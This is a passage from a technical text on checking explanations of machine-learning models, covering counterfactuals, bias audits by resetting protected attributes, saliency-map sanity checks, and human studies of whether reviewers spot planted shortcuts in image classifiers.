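People can write contrast examples by hand. A reviewer testing a model that classifies film reviews could change "the plot was gripping" to "the plot was dull", which changes the correct label, and check that the output turns negative. A generated edit changes the model's output, so the reviewer has to decide whether the correct label has changed too. If replacing the director's name turns a positive output negative, the correct label is still positive, and the reviewer has found a flaw that few people would have thought to test for.

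### Searched and specified changes

Counterfactuals for tables and images can also be searched or specified. An algorithm finds the change in a searched counterfactual, while the reviewer chooses it in a specified one and reruns the model, with no need for a loss function or distance measure. Specified changes take little enough computation to apply to every case in a file, but they can only test suspicions the reviewer already has.

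A search that can reveal an unsuspected feature can also miss one. Suppose a loan applicant has every advantage and scores 80. Losing any one of the job, the low debt or the postcode would reduce the score to 50, and the loan would be refused. A tool that returns only one counterfactual might well return the loss of the job, and the reviewer would see no sign that the postcode mattered. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the smallest change that alters a decision includes the person's race, then the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school example, the weighted search changed race for both of the black students and for none of the white students, although the same network had scored them all.

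Specified changes can also mislead a reviewer who looks only at the decision. An applicant with a steady job, high debt and the wrong postcode scores 20. Changing the postcode raises the score to 50, but the application is still refused, so a reviewer who recorded only decisions would conclude that the postcode had no effect. Reviewers should therefore record the score too.

### Altering a protected attribute

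Someone checking for discrimination can change a person's recorded sex or race, leave everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Barach (2026) builds an audit on this test in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. For each candidate, the audit sets the protected attributes to the values of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and notes the difference. Barach calls a changed decision a "flip".

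Barach then measured how well different signals identified the flips. The main data were census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for success at the screening stage of a job application. The model was a logistic regression that used sex, race, whether the person was 40 or over, education, working hours and type of employer. Of 14,653 test decisions, 8.0% were flips.

| Signal | AUC for identifying flips |
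|---|---|
| Protected attributes' share of total attribution | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Size of the score change when rescored | 0.963 |

The attribution signal did worse than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, and tended to rank unchanged decisions above changed ones. This happened because the signal does not account for the threshold, and near the threshold even a small contribution can decide the outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues gave the same explanation for feature weights.

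The comparison favors the winning signal, though, because that signal comes from the same rescoring that defines a flip. Anyone who can rescore a candidate can list the flips exactly, without predicting them. Barach also tested only one way of using attributions, a ratio, so the result doesn't rule out others. It is still good evidence against ranking cases for review by how much of the attribution falls on protected attributes, because even closeness to the threshold, which contains no information about bias, did far better.

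The two kinds of explanation also differed for one rejected candidate. Resetting the protected attributes raised the candidate's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance, but the attributions for sex, age and race accounted for only 21.5 points of that 38-point increase. This is probably because Barach computed the attributions from a linear approximation of the model.

The audit's results also depend on the values it resets attributes to. Rejections that turned into successes made up 0.9% of all decisions. The other changed decisions, 7.1% of the total, must have been successes that turned into rejections, which is strange because the test is supposed to give everyone the advantaged group's values. At least one of those values must have lowered people's scores. Changing one attribute at a time, in both directions, would have shown which.

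This kind of test also detects only a model's direct use of an attribute. When Barach corrected every flipped decision, women's success rate rose from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes and which the reset did not change.

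### Advice and diagnosis

Much of the research on counterfactuals aims to help people affected by a decision get a better one next time. They need changes they could make themselves, so designers hold features such as age and race fixed. A reviewer needs those features to vary. If the lender treats postcode as fixed, the refused loan applicant has no counterfactual, because no combination of job and debt reaches 60. The applicant would correctly learn that nothing within their control would help, but a reviewer using the same settings would not see that the postcode decided the outcome.

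In a real example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend, and one of DiCE's counterfactuals changed only her race, from African-American to Caucasian. She could do nothing with that information, but it is what someone auditing the model for bias would most want to see.

A valid counterfactual can still be poor advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that features in a model do not correspond neatly to actions in the world. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their time with the current employer, which may count against them in the model. The lender also decides which features to mention, and Barocas and colleagues worry that nobody checks how it uses that power.

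*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes advice, which is a recommendation, from a challenge to a decision, which requires evidence that the decision rested on something improper. A single counterfactual may not provide that evidence. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with either the wrong postcode or the wrong branch. If an applicant has both, changing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so the problem shows up only when both change. Three suspect features give seven combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

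### Many valid answers for one case

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one applicant in an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying explanations. Algorithms define the smallest change differently, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even one method can return several answers for the same input. Unlike conflicting attributions, conflicting counterfactuals are easy to check by running the model on each one, and often all of them change the prediction as claimed.

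When a decision has several valid counterfactuals, a developer looking for faults in their own model can learn something from each one. An outside auditor, however, risks seeing only those the model's owner chooses to show. For example, a lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can present a counterfactual about income without saying anything false. Auditors should therefore run the search themselves or, failing that, agree on the method, the distance measure and the number of counterfactuals before seeing any results.

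Quality scores don't settle which counterfactual to prefer. Common scores measure how close counterfactuals are to the original input, how few features they change, how varied they are, and how closely they resemble real data. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) found that many of these scores conflict, and found no clear guidelines beyond checking that the counterfactual changes the model's output.

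Multiplicity can also make a model look inconsistent. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) imagine two applicants with similar finances who are both refused. One learns that a salary increase of 10,000 would have been enough, while the other learns that they need a co-signer and a better credit score. Ezzeddine and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, and it would be unfair as advice. But both changes might work for both applicants, and the search may have happened to stop at a different one each time. A reviewer should try each applicant's counterfactual on the other before concluding that the model treats them differently.

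### What people count as close

Algorithms measure closeness with a formula, and two sets of experiments suggest that people judge it differently. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to edit images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, so that the network would read them correctly. Four standard algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same 50 images. The students changed the images much more than three of the algorithms did. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible, and they changed the images less than the other students did but still more than those three algorithms. The students' edited digits also looked more like typical examples of the right digit. The network's average confidence was 0.94 for the students' edits and 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms'.

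In one case from a pilot with five people and 30 simple drawings, the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the algorithms that found a counterfactual made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

The students drew with a digital pen, which is poorly suited to making faint changes to scattered pixels, so the experiment may exaggerate the difference. Delaney and colleagues also measured what people produce, which may not be what helps them judge a model. Rotor blades show how a person recognises a helicopter, but a reviewer also ought to know if the network's answer is so fragile that invisible changes to a few pixels make it classify a mushroom as a helicopter. It would therefore be a mistake to replace all computed counterfactuals with ones that look natural.

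*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) studied advice to loan applicants. In a pilot, 20 people imagined that a lender had refused them and chose between two counterfactuals, one of which was closer to their original profile by the standard distance measure. They picked the closer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In a second study, 41 people first made a series of choices that showed how hard they thought each feature would be to change. When the team weighted the distance measure accordingly for each person, participants preferred the counterfactual it ranked as closer in 80% of cases. Participants also had limits on what they would consider, and one rejected any change that required a credit score above 780.

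These results matter most when counterfactuals are used to give advice. A reviewer diagnosing the model isn't going to change jobs or pay off the debt, so personal effort is the wrong measure of distance for that purpose. But if people with the same refusal disagree about which change is smallest, a reviewer can learn little from a counterfactual being called "the closest" until the developer states how the software measured distance.

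### What one counterfactual implies about other cases

A reviewer who has to approve a model would like to learn about more than one applicant. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, worked out how much any method can promise. They list nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can do all of the following:

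- return an answer for every input
- mention only feature values that the input does not already have
- guarantee that every input with those values gets a different output from the original.

For example, a favoured postcode is the only new value that could help the refused loan applicant, but three applicants in the table have one and are still refused, with scores of 30, 50 and 50. A method must therefore either return nothing for this applicant or give up the guarantee.

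Amgoud and Cooper show that compatible sets of properties define five types of counterfactual, and that nearly all existing methods produce the weakest type. This type identifies a change that works for one input, with no guarantee that it works for any other. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from one counterfactual to cases where it may not apply, and become overconfident. A reviewer who sees that a favoured postcode would have secured one loan could easily come to believe that a favoured postcode secures loans in general.

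One of the stronger types describes a whole class of decisions. It identifies a value shared by every input in the class, so any input without that value must get a different output. Not every class has one. The loan model's refusals don't, because refused applicants have no answer in common. But every approved applicant has a favoured postcode, because applicants from elsewhere can't score more than 50, which is too low for approval. For someone deciding whether the lender may use the model, this is far more informative than any single applicant's counterfactual.

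Anyone can confirm the rule from the table when there are only three yes/no features. A model with 200 features has too many possible inputs to list, but a reviewer can still test a suspected rule by changing the postcodes of a large sample of approved applicants to ones outside the favoured areas and running the model again, since a single approval would disprove the rule.

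## Checking an explanation before a reviewer relies on it

A heat map can look convincing even when it barely reflects what the model learned. The checks below detect some of the worst failures, and most take only a few extra runs of the model.

### Repeat the explanation

The easiest check is to generate the explanation again for the same input and model with a new random seed, the number that fixes a method's random choices. LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, and many counterfactual searches make random choices, so the result can change. If the top features change places or an attribution changes sign, the original order or sign reflected sampling noise. For attributions, taking more samples usually fixes this.

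Counterfactuals can vary with the random seed used to search for them. One version of DiCE first replaces a single feature with the value from another person in the training data, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first change that alters the model's output. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports runs of this version on 500 census records, with 50 different seeds for the search and 50 for training the model. The average number of changed features varied more with the search seed than with the model seed. A reviewer using a method like this should collect results from many seeds and consider them together.

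The next step is to alter the input in a way that should not matter, such as shifting an X-ray by a pixel or adding £1 to an income. If the model's output stays the same but the explanation changes a lot, the explanation is a poor guide to similar cases. It may still be accurate for the original input, since gradients can vary that sharply between nearby inputs.

Passing shows only that the explanation is stable. A program that drew the same circle in the middle of every X-ray would pass perfectly.

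### Randomise the model's weights

A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps from before and after. If a map stays the same, it cannot reveal anything the network learned. In the main version of the test, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier.

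Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Both methods produce sharp, attractive pictures that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model.

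With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the values' signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero after randomising only the last layer. The outline survives because, with a black baseline, dark pixels receive almost no attribution and bright ones can receive a lot, even when the gradients are random. A reviewer should therefore compare the signed maps numerically as well as by eye.

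Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training examples and performs no better than chance on new ones. Its integrated-gradients maps of handwritten digits still traced the digits, and the team thought an analyst could mistake them for maps of a properly trained network. This version of the test requires training a second model, so few outside reviewers will be able to run it.

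A pass proves less than it seems to, because random noise passes easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, traced this to the way researchers measure similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

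where the terms in the denominator are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ with index *AB* is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as thoroughly changed. This helps to explain why plain gradients, which look like static, do so well.

The randomisation test only rules out maps that ignore the model's weights, but researchers still read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps for its new image model changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

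If a map stays similar after only part of the network is randomised, that does not necessarily show that the explanation method is faulty. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still process the image as before. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake behind a fish, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a network whose connections carry signals past each layer, and found that its outputs remained correlated with the original ones. An explanation should not change much if the model hasn't. The fairest use of the test is to randomise the whole network and reject a method whose maps still look similar.

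### Delete and insert the top features

A reviewer can test a feature ranking by removing or adding features in ranked order and recording the model's output after each step. A deletion test starts from the full input and removes the highest-ranked features first, so the output should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly. A ranking fails if the output changes no faster than it does when the reviewer removes or adds features in random order.

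Removing a feature means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can decide the test's result. With the all-zeros baseline, the refused loan applicant's attributions were 25 for the steady job, 25 for the low debt and 0 for the postcode. Replacing the job with a zero lowers the score from 50 to 20, and replacing the debt as well lowers it to 0. Replacing the postcode leaves the score unchanged because its value is already zero. The attributions pass the test, yet a favoured postcode would have reversed the refusal. If the replacements are ones, changing the job or the debt has no effect, and changing the postcode adds 30 points. A pass therefore applies only to the replacement values used, and testing an attribution with its own baseline can't reveal effects that the baseline hides.

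In an image, a grey square over part of a lung may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the square itself. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred copies to reduce this problem. Other researchers remove the top features from all the training data and train again, but the result then describes a new model instead of the one under review. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that scores can also differ between predicted classes, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

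A good ranking can also fail a deletion test. Suppose again that a lender refuses anyone with either the wrong postcode or the wrong branch, and that an applicant has both. Correcting the postcode alone does not change the refusal, so the deletion test suggests at first that the postcode did not matter. In an insertion test, which starts from an acceptable applicant, adding the wrong postcode is enough to cause a refusal. The deletion test would work better for a model that refuses only applicants with both faults, so it is worth running both tests.

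Deletion tests and weight randomisation tests can disagree. Guided Backpropagation does badly on weight randomisation, but it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in Binder and colleagues' deletion test, which used blurring. They attribute the disagreement to the randomisation test, which they say favours noisy maps. Another possible reason is that the edges in a photograph mostly belong to the main object, so blurring them would lower almost any classifier's score. If so, a method that highlights edges could pass a deletion test on ordinary photographs even if it ignored what the model learned. A reviewer who worries that a model relies on a hospital tag would do better to cover the tag and check whether the model's output changes. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in a model, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation should highlight.

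### Rerun the counterfactual and undo its changes

A reviewer can check whether a counterfactual works by running the model once. They enter the changed values in the form the live system accepts and see whether the output changes as expected. It may not if the search returned a fraction for a yes/no question and the value had to be rounded, or if the explanation software used an older copy of the model.

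The reviewer then undoes each change in turn. If the output stays changed after one is undone, that one was unnecessary. Take the loan applicant with every advantage, who is approved with a score of 80. A tool correctly reports that losing both the job and the low debt would lower the score to 30 and lead to refusal. Restoring only the job raises the score to 50, which is still a refusal, so losing the job was unnecessary. Restoring only the low debt also gives 50, so that change looks unnecessary too. But restoring both brings back the approval. The reviewer should therefore keep each unnecessary change reversed while testing the next. If the reviewer tests the job first, only the loss of low debt remains, and if the debt comes first, only the loss of the job remains.

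If undoing each change in a counterfactual separately restores the model's original output, no single change can be dropped. There may still be other counterfactuals, including ones closer to the original input. In some models, two changes can be dropped together even though neither can be dropped alone. If there are only a few changes, the reviewer can test every combination.

The DiCE runs on census records show that a working counterfactual can change more features than necessary. In half of the runs, the search could not change sensitive features. An exhaustive search without that restriction would never need more changes, because it could always return the restricted search's answer. Yet in 25 of 100 matched pairs of runs, the unrestricted search changed more features on average.

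### Whether faithfulness matters to people

These checks take time and are worth running only if a more faithful explanation helps its reader. Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw a curve with part of it highlighted and predicted whether an AI would put the curve in class A or B. Each curve combined a randomly wandering line with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that covered 15% of its length. The wandering line had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look.

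The team generated the AI's answers from the rule, not from a trained model, so it knew exactly which part of each curve a correct explanation should highlight. It then shifted the highlighting sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right region. Each participant saw one level throughout, first on 20 practice curves, each followed by the AI's answer, and then on 20 test curves without the answer. The main measure was the share of test curves on which the participant correctly predicted the AI's answer, where guessing gives 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

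| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They see this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

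Participants differed more than the averages suggest. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15. Better explanations seem to have increased the number of people who worked out the task, rather than helping everyone a little. Only 12 of the 23 who did well could describe the right pattern. The highlighting showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the curve beneath it.

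People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group and 59% of those who saw fully correct explanations. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only in the fully correct group, and only moderately. A reviewer's feeling that an explanation makes sense therefore cannot replace the checks above.

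The experiment gives good evidence that badly misplaced highlighting prevents people from learning what a model does. It doesn't show whether that highlighting was useless or harmful, because every group received an explanation. An 85% overlap also doesn't correspond to any particular score on a deletion test, so developers can't use the results to decide what score is good enough. The results do suggest that the checks are useful for rejecting bad explanations, but a slightly higher score may not help anyone.

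### Reviewers who see incorrect explanations

Other experiments gave people explanations that were wrong in a different sense. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) counted an explanation as incorrect if it did not fit the AI's answer, whether or not it reflected how the model worked. They recruited 136 people with some connection to birds or nature and used a short quiz to class 83 as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with an explanation, which was either a written description or three similar photographs. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six, and three of the explanations in each set were incorrect.

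Non-experts' final answers were right for about 49% of the birds when the explanation was correct, whether it was written or photographic. When the explanation was incorrect, they were right for 43% with written descriptions and 37% with photographs. These gaps are only suggestive, because a regression over all participants found no direct effect of correctness on final accuracy. The study also had no control condition in which people saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

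When experts had the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Matching photographs made the wrong answer more convincing. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but its three photographs were all of Tennessee warblers. That explanation counted as incorrect in the experiment, although it showed the right species. Screening out every explanation that does not fit the model's answer could therefore remove a useful warning.

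In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three saw an AI's answer, which was always right. One of these groups got no explanation, one got a correct explanation and one got an incorrect one. A language model wrote the incorrect explanations, which mentioned features visible in the photograph but described the wrong style.

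| | No AI | AI answer only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without help | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |

While they had the AI's help, people who saw incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those who saw correct ones, but not significantly worse than those who saw only the AI's answers. The differences between the three AI groups afterwards could be due to chance. However, people who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only answers. This matters in validation because the reviewer is trying to learn how a model works, not just copy its answers. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether incorrect explanations make people better or worse at catching its errors.

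### When someone else supplies the explanation

A party that supplies explanations can choose or shape them to mislead. For counterfactuals, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends limiting the supplier's choices in advance, because detecting cherry-picking afterwards is unreliable. In its experiments, changing the random seed often altered the usual quality scores more than deliberate selection did.

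The supplier should fix the whole procedure before seeing any results. That includes the model, the search method, the features it may change, the rule for ranking competing counterfactuals and the rule for breaking ties. If the search is random, the supplier should take the seeds from a list declared beforehand or report results over several seeds. Any limit on computing should be set in model runs instead of minutes, so that an auditor with a slower computer can repeat the search. Similar rules would suit attributions, with the baseline and the number of samples also fixed in advance.

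Reproducibility is the second safeguard. The supplier hands over the code, settings and seeds, and the auditor reruns the procedure. The auditor then tries other seeds to see whether the reported explanations were typical. The number of cases checked also matters. In one demonstration, the first ten cases showed no departures from the stated ranking rule, but the first 100 showed eight.

The third is standardisation. Regulators and firms in a field such as banking would agree on acceptable methods, distance measures and reporting rules, which would leave each supplier with fewer choices to exploit.

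Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure can produce the reported explanation. The supplier may have tried other procedures and not reported them. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the cases only after the supplier has committed to a procedure.

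## Looking for reliance on the wrong features

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still not help a reviewer find a shortcut. The reviewer has to notice the suspicious feature and take it seriously enough to hold the model back. Early demonstrations suggested that people could do this quite easily with feature attributions. In later experiments with planted shortcuts, reviewers' success depended largely on whether they already knew what to look for.

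### The early case for attribution

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so its predictions came to depend on the snow instead of the animal. They then showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They answered both questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

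| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study's conditions favoured it. There was no comparison group that looked again without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds just by thinking again. In two of the ten photographs, the animal and the background conflicted, and 12 students suspected that the model was using the background from its answers alone. Someone reviewing a real model rarely has such revealing examples picked out for them.

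Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. About a fifth of the horse photographs in a standard image collection carried a source tag, a line of text showing where the picture came from. Heat maps for one classifier trained on the collection highlighted the tag instead of the horse, which suggested that the classifier relied on the tag. The team confirmed this by editing photographs. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's photograph.

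Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so a reviewer who looked at heat maps for five of them at random would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the tag. To address this, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heat maps for a whole set of images and automatically grouped similar maps, a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. A person then judges whether each group reflects a proper way of doing the task. For the horses, some groups centred on the animal and its rider, and others on the tag.

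### What testers went by

In both of these cases, the feature was easy to recognise once a map highlighted it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would act on such maps. They asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breed for each, and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

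One model was sound. Some had faults that made them name the wrong breeds, such as random labels in the training data or a final layer reset to random weights. Another relied on the background, because each of the ten breeds had its own scene in the training photographs. Every beagle, for example, stood in front of a canyon, and every Great Pyrenees stood in snow. The test photographs used the same pairings, so it was hard to tell from the model's answers that it relied on the background.

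The testers firmly rejected the models that named the wrong breeds, but they mostly went by the breeds and rarely by the maps. They could not do that with the background model, and their median ratings were less decisive:

| Type of map | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, testers tended not to recommend the background model, though some still did. With integrated gradients, they did not tell the two models apart, and their average rating was slightly higher for the background model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81). For all three types of map, most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Many of those who saw integrated gradients therefore noticed something odd but did not treat it as a reason to reject the model.

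The experiment had no condition in which testers saw the model's answers without a map, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed to the low ratings. Many people can easily check dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that testers might rely less on a model's answers in a task they know nothing about.

### Planting a shortcut and measuring the model's reliance on it

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added the missing comparison and also varied what people knew in advance. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. Before training, they added either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. People can see the tag and the stripes at a glance but can easily overlook the blur.

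A model may ignore a planted signal, so the team needed proof that it had become a shortcut. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the altered class, added the signal and counted how many the model now assigned to that class. The result is the spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}=P\bigl(f(x^{+c})=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the class the model gives to image *x*, *j* is the altered class, and *x* with the superscript +*c* is the same image with signal *c* added. If a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

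They then compared saliency maps from flawed and sound models using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical maps. Their three measures correspond to different situations a reviewer might face. The table gives the range of scores on hand X-rays for four methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desirable score | Tag | Blur |
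|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The flawed model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map marking only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The flawed and sound models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The flawed and sound models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

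Known signal detection represents the case where a reviewer suspects the signal and picks an image that contains it. The heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. This is unsurprising because a heat map can show where a model responded but not which property of that area it responded to.

The cause-for-concern measure represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the signal and looks only at ordinary images. When the signal was a tag, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.75, so the flawed model's maps looked much like the sound model's. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the team regards as weak similarity. A reviewer might still not notice the difference, because a reviewer normally has only one model and no sound model to compare it with. Maps from two sound models might also differ by as much.

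The false-alarm scores suggest that a reviewer could also reject a good model. When a sound model processed a tagged X-ray, its map still tended to highlight the tag, although adding a tag hardly ever changed the model's answer. Guided Backpropagation was the best of the four methods at marking a known tag and the worst for false alarms. Both results are consistent with it resembling an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses them.

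The study also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example images. When the team supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method detected the model's reliance on it, but it struggled to detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When the team tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the flawed and sound models looked alike.

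### Reviewers with and without a warning

For the human experiment, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and gave the other group no warning. Participants judged dog-breed models on the same five-point scale as in 2020. Some saw only the models' answers. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores or the training images that had most influenced each answer. These were the median recommendations:

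| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning or an explanation, people recommended the flawed model as readily as the sound one. SmoothGrad lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Concept activation had the same effect. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests that people became more doubtful in general rather than noticing the shortcut.

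A warning did not help people who saw only the answers. They gave the flawed model a 4 and the sound one a 3. SmoothGrad users who were warned still rated the flawed model 3 or higher. Only people with both a warning and concept activation scores gave it a median rating of 2.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had no warning. That is right if an effective explanation must lead people to reject a bad model. But an organisation could treat a lukewarm rating as a reason to investigate further, so a drop from 4 to 3 has some value. The medians also don't show how many individuals rejected the model. If the members of a validation team listen to each other, it may be enough for one of them to spot the problem.

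### A reply: the information may be there

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations can contain more evidence of an unknown shortcut than these results suggest. They replaced the human reviewer with a trained classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then predicted whether explanations from the remaining 60 came from flawed or sound models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5.

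Integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image lacked the planted signal and belonged to a class never paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those integrated gradients maps that would alert a person.

They also showed why the 2022 similarity scores are hard to interpret. On artificial explanations, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 for known signal detection, while pure noise scored 0.965. The corresponding divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51, and that gap makes it obvious that the noise was useless. This is a good objection to the numerical measures, but it doesn't affect the experiment with 200 people.

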